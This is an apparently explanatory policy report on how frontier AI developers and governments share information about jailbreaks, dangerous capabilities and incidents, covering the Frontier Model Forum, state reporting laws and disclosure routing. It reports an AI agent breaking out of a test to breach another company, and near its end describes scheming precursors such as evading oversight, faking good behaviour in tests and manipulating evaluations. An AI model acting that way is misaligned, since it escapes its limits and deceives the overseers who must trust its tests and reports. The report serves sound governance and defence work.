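# Designing information-sharing institutions for frontier AI risks

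## What an information-sharing institution for frontier AI is

An information-sharing institution for frontier AI is a standing body through which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, exchange what they learn about the dangers of those models. Governments and outside researchers sometimes take part. A developer might report an attempt to steal a model or a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It might also report that tests of a new model found a capability of concern, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon.

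Each developer sees these things mainly in its own models and among its own users. The people who could act on what it finds often work elsewhere, in a rival's safeguards team, a government agency, or a hospital whose software the model can now break into. Ordinary commercial arrangements do little to get the information to them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the training programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the testing non-profit FAR.AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of weapons-related jailbreaks through bounty programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement. Those agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

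A working jailbreak posted online reaches attackers before the developer has blocked it. This is usually called an information hazard, the risk that true information does harm by reaching someone who can misuse it. A sharing body therefore has to get information quickly to some people while keeping it from others, and neither open publication nor company secrecy does both.

In finance and electricity, firms exchange security information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body that serves one sector. In July 2025, the US government called for an AI-ISAC to do this for AI security. An AI developer has more to lose by sharing information than a bank does, because a developer that reports a jailbreak or a dangerous capability is often describing a fault in its own product, whereas a bank that warns other banks about a fraud campaign is describing an attacker.

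### Sharing, reporting and response

"Information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The fullest attempt to distinguish them is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit that runs the main sharing agreement among frontier developers. The brief compares the three on four points.

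| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any harm | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Varies with the incident |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by the authority | Containment and repair |
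| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The affected company's own teams and others the incident touches |

Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting is usually a legal duty that begins when an event meets a written definition.

Events around one model in June 2026 show all three. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its strongest cybersecurity model with heavy safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon soon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026), Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. This was information sharing because one company told another something useful about its model when no law required it to.

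Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the issue with US officials. This resembles incident reporting, because a company told an authority about a particular event. But it was informal, since no legal threshold triggered it and Amazon had not built the model.

Officials responded within days, spending hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, but no details about the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that the company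 suspended both for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was while the model was offline. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out both positions in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration relied on a report from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS identified the problem as the government's lack of a standing process for receiving such reports, reproducing the attack and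 judging its severity.

In Anthropic's later tests, every model, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to want the finding to look minor. If the finding was dangerous, the makers of the other models needed it as much as Anthropic did, and if it was routine, the officials who were about to restrict Fable 5 needed to know that. So an exchange between Amazon and Anthropic alone left out someone whose decision depended on the facts.

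A legal duty to report would not necessarily have filled the gap, because such duties apply only above a threshold. Many instructive events fall below it, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that a very broad duty to report would discourage firms from volunteering early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, instead recommends making near-miss reports compulsory. Its main example is the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Californian officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

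The two positions are closer than they look. GovAI objects partly that reports stop at the regulator, and even a regulator that receives every near miss needs a way to pass the lessons on to other developers. The Forum represents companies that a wider duty would bind, so its preference for voluntary channels is also a preference for fewer obligations on its members. Its point about deterrence may still be right.

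### The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Its founding mandate included setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information on AI safety and risks among companies, governments and other interested parties. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six.

The mechanism took about twenty months to appear. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), its staff spent a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what firms could share and arrange legal protection. They also ran small trials, in which the Forum helped notify researchers doing the same work at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. In March 2025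 all six members signed a voluntary agreement covering flaws in models, threats to them and capabilities of concern, with limits on what recipients may do with the information. The first version was open only to members, one of the three groups in the mandate.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with non-member developers, to open more channels to governments where needed, and to circulate tools too sensitive to publish.

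The May 2026 brief added that the first year's results were "promising" and that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In both documents, the Forum is describing its own work, and the companies whose conduct is in question support the Forum. Neither document gives the number of items shared, names a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or shows whether all six firms contribute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for the public to be told how much the channel is used.

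There is some outside evidence that firms use the channel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, described the three companies sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a rival model on a stronger model's outputs against the terms set by the stronger model's owner. This is good evidence that competitors will use the Forum when they have a common adversary and a commercial loss to prevent, but much weaker evidence that a company will use it to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure in its own model.

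Since then the Forum has done more on standards than on membership. In June its executive director, Chris Meserole, presented the agreement to a US House subcommittee as a complement to the ISACs and to the voluntary channels that many developers already have with the US government (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He advised Congress to strengthen such channels before creating new ones, and to favour "signal rather than volume".

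Fable 5 went offline eight days later. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, which expressly covers jailbreaks, but Anthropic did not mention the Forum in its timeline of the episode. At the end of June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners. By November the Forum had proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws, and wrote that it grades added capability, scope and ease of deployment, among other things. A common scale helps a sharing body because recipients can judge an item without first repeating the sender's work.

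xAI and Nvidia were not among the six Frontier Model Forum members that Meserole named in June, though both were among the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In May, the Forum still described wider participation as work in progress and sharing with governments as something to explore. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), three of the Forum's members are also planning a separate safety standards body, without government oversight, that they hope to launch by early 2027.

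### A claim about design

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also argues that a sharing institution should be "purpose-built". Its founders should settle at the outset what the exchange is for, who needs which kinds of information, and what form of governance will keep participants contributing. In the Forum's view, a vague mandate leaves participants with too much low-value material that lacks context or any clear bearing on a decision they have to make, while important items fail to reach the people who need them because nobody is responsible for receiving that kind of information or acting on it.

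Both could happen in one institution. A contributor who does not know what the exchange is for cannot tell which items matter, so the safe course is to send them all. The recipients then learn to skim. An urgent warning arrives among all the other items, addressed to everyone, and each reader can reasonably suppose that someone else is responsible for it.

The Forum offers little evidence for this beyond its own first year. It refers to lessons from aviation and nuclear energy but does not examine a case from either. The same brief also contains a serious competing explanation, that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage. If fear keeps firms from sharing, a precise mandate will not get them to share.

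The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Perhaps no one at the company was responsible for such messages, the fault the Forum describes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may instead fear that a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue them.

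The Fable 5 case is similarly ambiguous. A channel with a defined subject already connected the company that found the jailbreak to the company that had to fix it, but the matter still ended in a shutdown and a public quarrel over severity. A defender of the Forum's argument can reply that the channel lacked a designated recipient in government and an agreed severity scale, which a careful founder would have settled beforehand. A sceptic can answer that the Forum had been working on the problem for almost three years and had settled neither.

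The demand to settle things "at the outset" is the most doubtful part of the argument. The Forum has said it expects to refine its arrangement over time, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. Exchanges in older industries offer a better test of the argument than the Forum's short record. If it is right, exchanges that began with loose mandates should show both faults and should have struggled to repair them once participants had lost interest. An exchange that started with a vague purpose, earned its members' trust and defined its purpose later would be evidence against the argument.

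## Setting the objectives and the scope

Founders can write the objective of an exchange by starting from a decision that shared information could change. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets its own model to give step-by-step help with a nerve agent. Learning of this could change whether the head of safeguards at each of the other developers decides to block the same prompt. If the prompt is already circulating, they have to decide within a day or so.

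This determines the class of information to share. The head of safeguards needs the prompt, the models and versions it worked on, how often it worked, and any sign that attackers have used it. An account of how the sender's own review missed the flaw can wait. Founders then decide how recipients may use the information. Recipients need permission to run the prompt against their own models and to train filters on it. The sender will want to bar them from publishing it, quoting it in a sales pitch, or using the answers it produces to make a model better at chemistry.

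Founders who start by listing what developers know about safety will produce a list with no obvious limit, and may overlook the decision that matters. In the Fable 5 episode, officials had to decide within days whether to restrict a model, and the most relevant fact was whether other companies' models could produce the same exploit. Anthropic published that comparison only afterwards. An exchange built to collect jailbreaks for engineers would not have given officials this comparison in time.

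### Four possible objectives

People who propose an information exchange for frontier AI usually have some mix of four objectives in mind. The decisions involved, and the people who make them, differ considerably from one objective to another.

| Objective | Decision to be changed | Who decides, and how fast | What the exchange needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defence against misuse | Whether to block a technique or an account | Safeguards and security teams, in hours or days | Working technical detail and strict limits on its use |
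| Early warning to government | Whether to warn possible victims, prepare defences or restrict a model | Officials with the power to act, in hours for an attack and weeks for a new capability | Evidence that officials can reproduce, and a way to rank severity |
| Learning from near misses | Whether to change a test environment, a training method or a procedure | Engineering and safety leads, over weeks or months | Candid accounts of causes, and people to analyse them |
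| Holding firms to account | Whether to investigate, penalise or order a repair | A regulator, after the event | Legal powers, named firms and complete records |

Shared defence requires the least candour, since a sender can usefully describe an attack without disclosing how its staff let it through. Early warning requires more capacity from the recipient. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a report that stays in a state agency with limited authority takes as much work to produce as any other but brings little of the benefit.

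To learn from a near miss, other developers need to know a lot about the company reporting it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that outsiders still could not answer: how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. Honest answers could help another developer avoid the same mistake, but they could also embarrass the company that gave them.

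Accountability needs identities and completeness. A regulator cannot penalise an anonymous firm, and a voluntary channel lets the worst performer stay silent.

### The Forum's scope as a worked case

The Frontier Model Forum chose shared defence, and its agreement is the best available example of a narrow scope. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every item must fall into one of three categories:

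- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. An item might describe a group of attackers, their method, or technical traces they leave behind.
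- **Capabilities of concern.** The Forum's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Recipients may use an item for nine purposes. They may use it to improve threat detection, safeguards and misuse monitoring, look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, and plan incident responses. They may also use it to design safety evaluations, correct known safety gaps when training a model, carry out safety research, and write internal safety policies. Most of these purposes carry an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only".

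A charter could list what members may and may not do with the information they receive. For example, a member that receives prompts that lead a model to write working attack code might be allowed to test its own model with them, train a filter to recognise them, and search for accounts that have sent them. It might be forbidden to use the resulting code to train a better programming assistant. Some uses will be hard to classify, because the examples that teach a model to recognise an exploit can also help teach it to write one, and "safety research" could cover much work on capabilities. The charter therefore also needs to name someone to rule on doubtful uses.

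Nearly all of the nine purposes concern the recipient's own models and systems. None clearly covers warning a water utility whose software the attack code would break, or passing the item to a government. That boundary is reasonable for an exchange among developers, but it means that early warning to government will need new permissions, and inviting officials to join would not be enough.

The Forum argues that limiting the scope to a defined set of risks brings together the teams who build the technical fixes, and that these teams keep participating because they receive what they need. A short list of purposes also gives lawyers something definite to approve. The evidence is thin, though. In the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the institute's index of company safety practices, reviewers said it was unclear how the agreement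 was implemented and used.

### What a narrow scope leaves out

A list of known risks will leave out unforeseen ones, including some that are closely related to the exchange's purpose. For example, an agent might escape a test environment and attack another company. This would fall outside the Forum's threat category, which covers attacks on models rather than by them. The developer could submit the event under model autonomy, as evidence of a capability, but the most useful lesson might be that somebody had misconfigured the test environment, which is neither a capability nor a flaw in the model.

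Other harms are further from the Forum's scope. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites psychological manipulation and damage to users' mental health as harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate. A developer that found its model drawing some users into delusions would have no obvious category for the finding. The Forum can fairly answer that it meant to cover only large-scale risks to public safety and that other bodies can deal with the rest, but this answer works only if those bodies exist.

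It is better to keep the list of categories short and easy to change than to widen it in advance, which would bring back the vague mandate that the Forum warned against. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give agencies a limited power to revise what companies must report, because the events worth reporting change as people come to understand them. Some will become routine and can be dropped from the list. An exchange can do the same by letting its members amend the categories at fixed intervals without reopening the whole agreement. The Forum spent a year on its original terms, which would be far too long when a new kind of incident appears.

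Founders can also keep a separate route for items that fit no category. Senders would have to explain in one sentence which decision the item might change, and someone would read these submissions on a slower schedule than urgent warnings. If several firms use the route for the same kind of event, the members have a reason to add a category. Contributors may start to treat the side route as the main one, so the host should count the submissions it receives.

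### Distillation and the limits of a safety mandate

Members can also widen the scope to suit their own interests. For example, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that AI companies were sharing information about adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is often legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The companies object when an outsider does it against their terms of service.

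The safety argument came first, at least in public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published six weeks before the Bloomberg report, argued that a copied model can keep the original's abilities while learning little or none of its safety training. A model that copied advanced coding skills this way could help attackers, with few safeguards to stop them. Meserole's June testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), added that once someone releases such a model openly, anyone can misuse it without worrying about safeguards at all.

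Others, such as Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, saw the decision as an effort to protect proprietary information. His brief, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), called distillation a significant business risk because many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones.

Both descriptions can be true, and the sharing probably fits the agreement. A campaign that uses false accounts to extract a model's outputs is arguably an attempt at unauthorised access, which puts it among the threats. The members' decision about whether to block certain accounts is also one they would make for safety reasons.

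The safety argument for sharing information about distillation does not cover every case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, those who distil models for harmful purposes target scientific reasoning, coding, image processing and "general reasoning", which cover most of what customers pay for in a frontier model. The Forum also acknowledges that every method it describes has harmless uses. A small company that breaks the terms of service to train a customer-service bot has taken something of commercial value but has done little to help an attacker. If members share that company's account details too, the scope of the exchange depends on terms of service that the members write themselves, rather than on public safety.

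A charter that covers distillation should require evidence of danger. A sender could show, for instance, that the account was systematically extracting help with hacking or weapons-related work, or that the likely result was an openly released model with those abilities and without the safeguards. Members could pursue other violations through ordinary commercial channels. This would exclude some, perhaps most, of the cases the companies care about. But an exchange that spends its time protecting members' revenue will find it harder to persuade governments and smaller developers that its other warnings are about safety, and it invites questions from competition authorities.

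However, distillation gave rivals a reason to start exchanging account data and attack patterns. Staff who have worked together on this commercial threat may find it easier to call one another about a dangerous jailbreak, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

### Why learning and accountability are hard to combine

Learning from failures and punishing them are the objectives most likely to undermine each other. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and found that systems built to serve both goals are rare. The two goals lead to opposite design choices. A system for learning needs people to volunteer their own mistakes, and they will not if the report goes to an agency that can fine them.

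Aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Pilots and other staff can report other safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes the identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

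Separation alone does not make people report. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system did not work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines. The developers compete more fiercely over technical information, and their staff have almost no unions like those that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

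An exchange devoted to learning gives up the benefits of accountability. One study that Wei and Heim review found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because firms took more care. A founder who promises contributors that they won't be punished should expect punishment to come from someone else.

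In a longer version of their study, Wei and Heim suggest running several systems with one goal each, such as a confidential channel for learning and a public reporting line that can lead to audits. This seems right for frontier AI, although separate systems can make data hard to combine. That has happened with cybersecurity incidents in the United States, where 22 federal agencies have set at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Separate systems for AI would need common definitions from the start.

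The evidence from the nine industries also applies imperfectly here, because Wei and Heim left out security incidents, in which outsiders attack an AI system. These incidents make up much of what the Forum's members share. Publishing a full account of a safety hazard usually helps everyone, but publishing a working attack also helps attackers. The finding about punishment probably holds for both hazards and attacks, but the case for circulating lessons widely is weaker for jailbreaks than for badly designed tests.

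### The dispute over near misses

This conflict is sharpest for near misses, because they are plentiful and nobody has been hurt. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a system that covers only harmful events will miss most of the incidents people could learn from.

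The Forum wants these events reported through voluntary channels, while GovAI wants governments to make reporting compulsory. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the law already covers, which is less than the phrase "mandatory incident reporting" suggests. Three American states have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident", but as of December 2026, only California's is in force.

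| Law | Signed | In force | Usual deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, later amended | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions | 72 hours |

The dates come from law firms' summaries: Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Wilson Sonsini's account of the Illinois law.

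All three laws define the term identically, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
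3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

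Three of the four kinds therefore require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty to report it under this definition unless someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments want to hear of such events before they cause harm. They also concluded that the Hugging Face breach may well have fallen outside the fourth kind, mainly because it was hard to show that the breach demonstrated greater catastrophic risk. Their deeper objection is that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer often needs to investigate before it can establish deception or increased risk.

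Arnold and Llerena propose that the duty to report an event should depend on how much the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security would all be candidates. Since the states ask for little more than a date, a reason and a short description, they think the duty can cover many more events without becoming a burden.

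A weakness of the proposal is that a company's lawyers can interpret "unexpected" as they like. Wei and Heim report that when American car safety rules did not make clear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One company later recalled cars for the exact faults it had disputed. Broad triggers would need written rules and examples, which is partly why Arnold and Llerena ask for rulemaking powers.

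The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, warns that a law covering every anomaly would discourage voluntary sharing and send regulators reports they cannot use. It also warns against rules that would make taking part in an exchange trigger a duty to report. This concern is serious because a member's lawyer may block an item if sending it amounts to admitting that a reportable event has occurred.

GovAI can point to this year's record in reply. The public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached, and the AI firms' own disclosures, while existing reporting laws did little to reveal them. GovAI's proposed scheme is less punitive than the word "mandatory" suggests. It would cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, require independent investigation of serious incidents, and trial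 safe harbours for firms that come forward early.

Voluntary disclosure also has a fault that the Forum does not address. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that describes its failures openly attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A few silent companies do little damage in an industry with thousands of reporters, but frontier AI has so few developers that a single silent one may hold a large share of the relevant experience.

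Experience in other industries does not settle whether reporting should be compulsory or voluntary. Near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary, though Wei and Heim note that they need not be. They also note that researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed combining compulsory reporting of certain incidents with a voluntary option.

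A mixture of that kind looks like the best answer. Governments could require developers to send a short notice of any event on a short list of near misses, such as the theft of model weights or an agent reaching an outside company's systems without permission, whether or not it caused harm. Developers would voluntarily share the causes, the failed safeguards and the lesser events through a confidential exchange. The list would have to stay short because several hundred near misses for each harmful event would be too many for any office to read. If firms then stopped using the exchange, the Forum's prediction would have been right and legislators should narrow the list.

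### Rewriting a vague clause

A charter for a new exchange might easily begin like this:

> The Exchange promotes the safe development of artificial intelligence by enabling the timely sharing of relevant safety information among members and other stakeholders.

Nobody could use this sentence to decide whether to send a particular item. It leaves "relevant" and "timely" to each contributor, and the final phrase could include anyone. A version written for shared defence against misuse might read:

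> The Exchange helps each member's head of safeguards decide, within 24 hours of receiving an item, whether to block a technique that obtains help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks from a frontier model. A member sends an item when its staff have reproduced such a technique and have reason to think that it works on another developer's model. The item contains the prompts, the models and versions tested, the success rate, and any evidence that attackers are using the technique. Recipients may use an item to test, repair and monitor their own models, but not to improve a model's general abilities, to advertise, or to set prices. The host's safety officer rules on doubtful cases within two working days. A member may share evidence that a model is being copied through distillation only where it shows an attempt to extract the ability to help with these attacks.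 A member may send an item that does not meet the criteria above, such as one about another risk, if it names the decision that the item could change. The host keeps these items apart from urgent ones, and members review them every three months and vote on whether to amend the criteria.

The figures are choices that founders would have to test. Twenty-four hours may be too long for a spreading jailbreak and too short for a small team at a weekend. Requiring senders to reproduce a technique keeps out rumours, but it delays warnings from senders who lack access to the affected model. Founders might therefore accept an unreproduced item if the sender clearly marks it as unreproduced.

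Clause 2 still does not cover an agent's escape from a test environment. Founders who want reports of such escapes should write a separate clause addressed to the engineers who build these environments. The clause should give the engineers weeks to write each report and promise that specified parties will not see it.

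## Deciding who receives what

A promise that certain people will not see a report is one entry in a larger table, which founders should fill in before the exchange opens. The rows are possible recipients and the columns are classes of information. Each cell states whether the recipient gets the full detail, only the conclusion, or nothing, and how soon. Four questions decide the entry:

1. Can the recipient act on the information?
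2. Does acting require the detail, or only the conclusion?
3. What harm would a leak from this recipient do?
4. What will the recipient send back?

A cloud host that only rents computers to a model's developer cannot change how the model answers, so it should receive no information about a jailbreak. But some hosts also sell access to other companies' models and run their own filters. These hosts need the exact prompt to block the jailbreak, and they can report which customers have tried it.

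Many answers carry over from one class of information to another, so founders can begin with a general version.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs | Main harm from a leak | What it can send back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers' safeguards teams | Test and repair their own models | Working detail | A rival learns of the sender's weakness or progress | Results on their own models, and fixes |
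| Cloud hosts | Cut off an account or shut down a runaway agent | Account names, times, machine addresses | Exposure of customers | Logs, and signs of the same activity elsewhere |
| Government evaluators | Repeat a test and compare models | The full test method | Attackers get a recipe, and developers stop cooperating | An independent view of severity |
| Security agencies | Trace attackers and warn operators of vital services | Enough to recognise the threat | Adversaries learn what the agencies know | Intelligence on who is trying to misuse models |
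| Foreign AI institutes | Test models at home and advise their governments | Usually the conclusion | A competing state learns where to direct its research | Their own test results |
| Outside researchers | Explain causes and devise defences | A sample without the dangerous parts | Early publication | Analysis that companies lack time for |
| Possible victims | Patch, change passwords, search their records | What to fix, and how urgently | Attackers reach unpatched systems | Evidence of what happened |
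| The public | Stop using a product or press for new rules | The conclusion | None beyond publication itself | Scrutiny, and new reports |

Government recipients need the closest check, because an office can have a suitable title but be unable to respond. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) look for security good enough for sensitive material, the expertise to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They expect governments to need time to develop all four, and suggest sending biological and cyber reports to different specialist agencies.

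Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity for developers, under which only those that contribute information receive any. This works for analysis and test datasets, which developers could otherwise get without contributing. It is a poor rule for urgent warnings. If members withhold a warning about a jailbreak from a developer that never contributes, that developer's model stays vulnerable, and attackers can use it to harm people who had no say in the arrangement.

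### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The most detailed plan for routing one class of information is a June 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. Its drafters interviewed 66 experts and adapted a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw privately tells the people who can fix it before publishing anything. They divide the work among three roles:

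- **Finders** discover the capability. They may work for the developer, a testing contractor or a government, or be independent researchers.
- **A coordinator**, preferably a government office, receives the reports, sorts them by subject and urgency, and passes them on.
- **Defenders** reduce the danger. They include government agencies, other developers, cloud hosts, and specialised firms such as companies that make DNA to order.

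In one of the drafters' hypothetical cases, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian agency for cyber defence. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find the flaws so they can be patched. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

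The plan depends on knowing the defenders in advance. Each type of risk would have a standing working group under a lead agency, such as the health department for biological weapons and CISA for hacking. The coordinator could then send an item to the whole group at once, and the agencies would already know whom to work with. No existing agency clearly covers models that act autonomously in dangerous ways, so the coordinator would keep those cases until a better-suited body could take them over.

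Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques. These details would be valuable to a thief, but defenders can usually patch a power grid without them. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, would give governments a description of current and planned training runs, including the architecture and methods, so that officials can anticipate new risks as well as respond to reported ones. An exchange set up for early warning doesn't need this material, and a leak would do less harm if the exchange had never collected it.

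The drafters did not want a single, broad ISAC. A bipartisan group of US senators had suggested exploring one to help monitor "AI risks", but the drafters thought a team handling every kind of AI risk would receive an enormous number of reports and respond too slowly to the few that pointed to extreme harm. They also noted that ISACs usually belong to the private sector, while findings about weapons require tight security and close ties to national security agencies. They estimated that a narrower government office would receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year and need 15 staff and about $8 million.

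A private centre could meet the objection about volume by keeping its scope narrow. The AI-ISAC that the government called for in 2025 is for AI security, which is narrower than "AI risks". The objection about secrecy is harder to meet, since a private centre would need government clearances and secure facilities to handle the most sensitive findings. But developers may fear that a government office would respond to their warning by restricting their model.

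The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA released in January 2025, is the closest thing the US government has published to instructions for contributors. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and what the agency may do after receiving it. It covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help a developer whose model had unexpectedly become good at designing biological viruses. Every government recipient in the table should publish something similar, because a contributor who knows what an agency will do with a report can judge how much detail to send.

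### How early, and to which countries

A dangerous capability rarely develops all at once, so founders also have to decide when a finding is worth sending. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) borrow a method from nuclear safety and break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. They arrange these in zones leading towards a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

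Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the earliest zones, a model can reason about itself and the people who oversee it. Further along, it can work out that it would need to evade or weaken their oversight. It can then lie about its abilities or fake good behaviour in tests, first under weak and later under strong oversight. In the zone next to the red line, it can manipulate its evaluations undetected.

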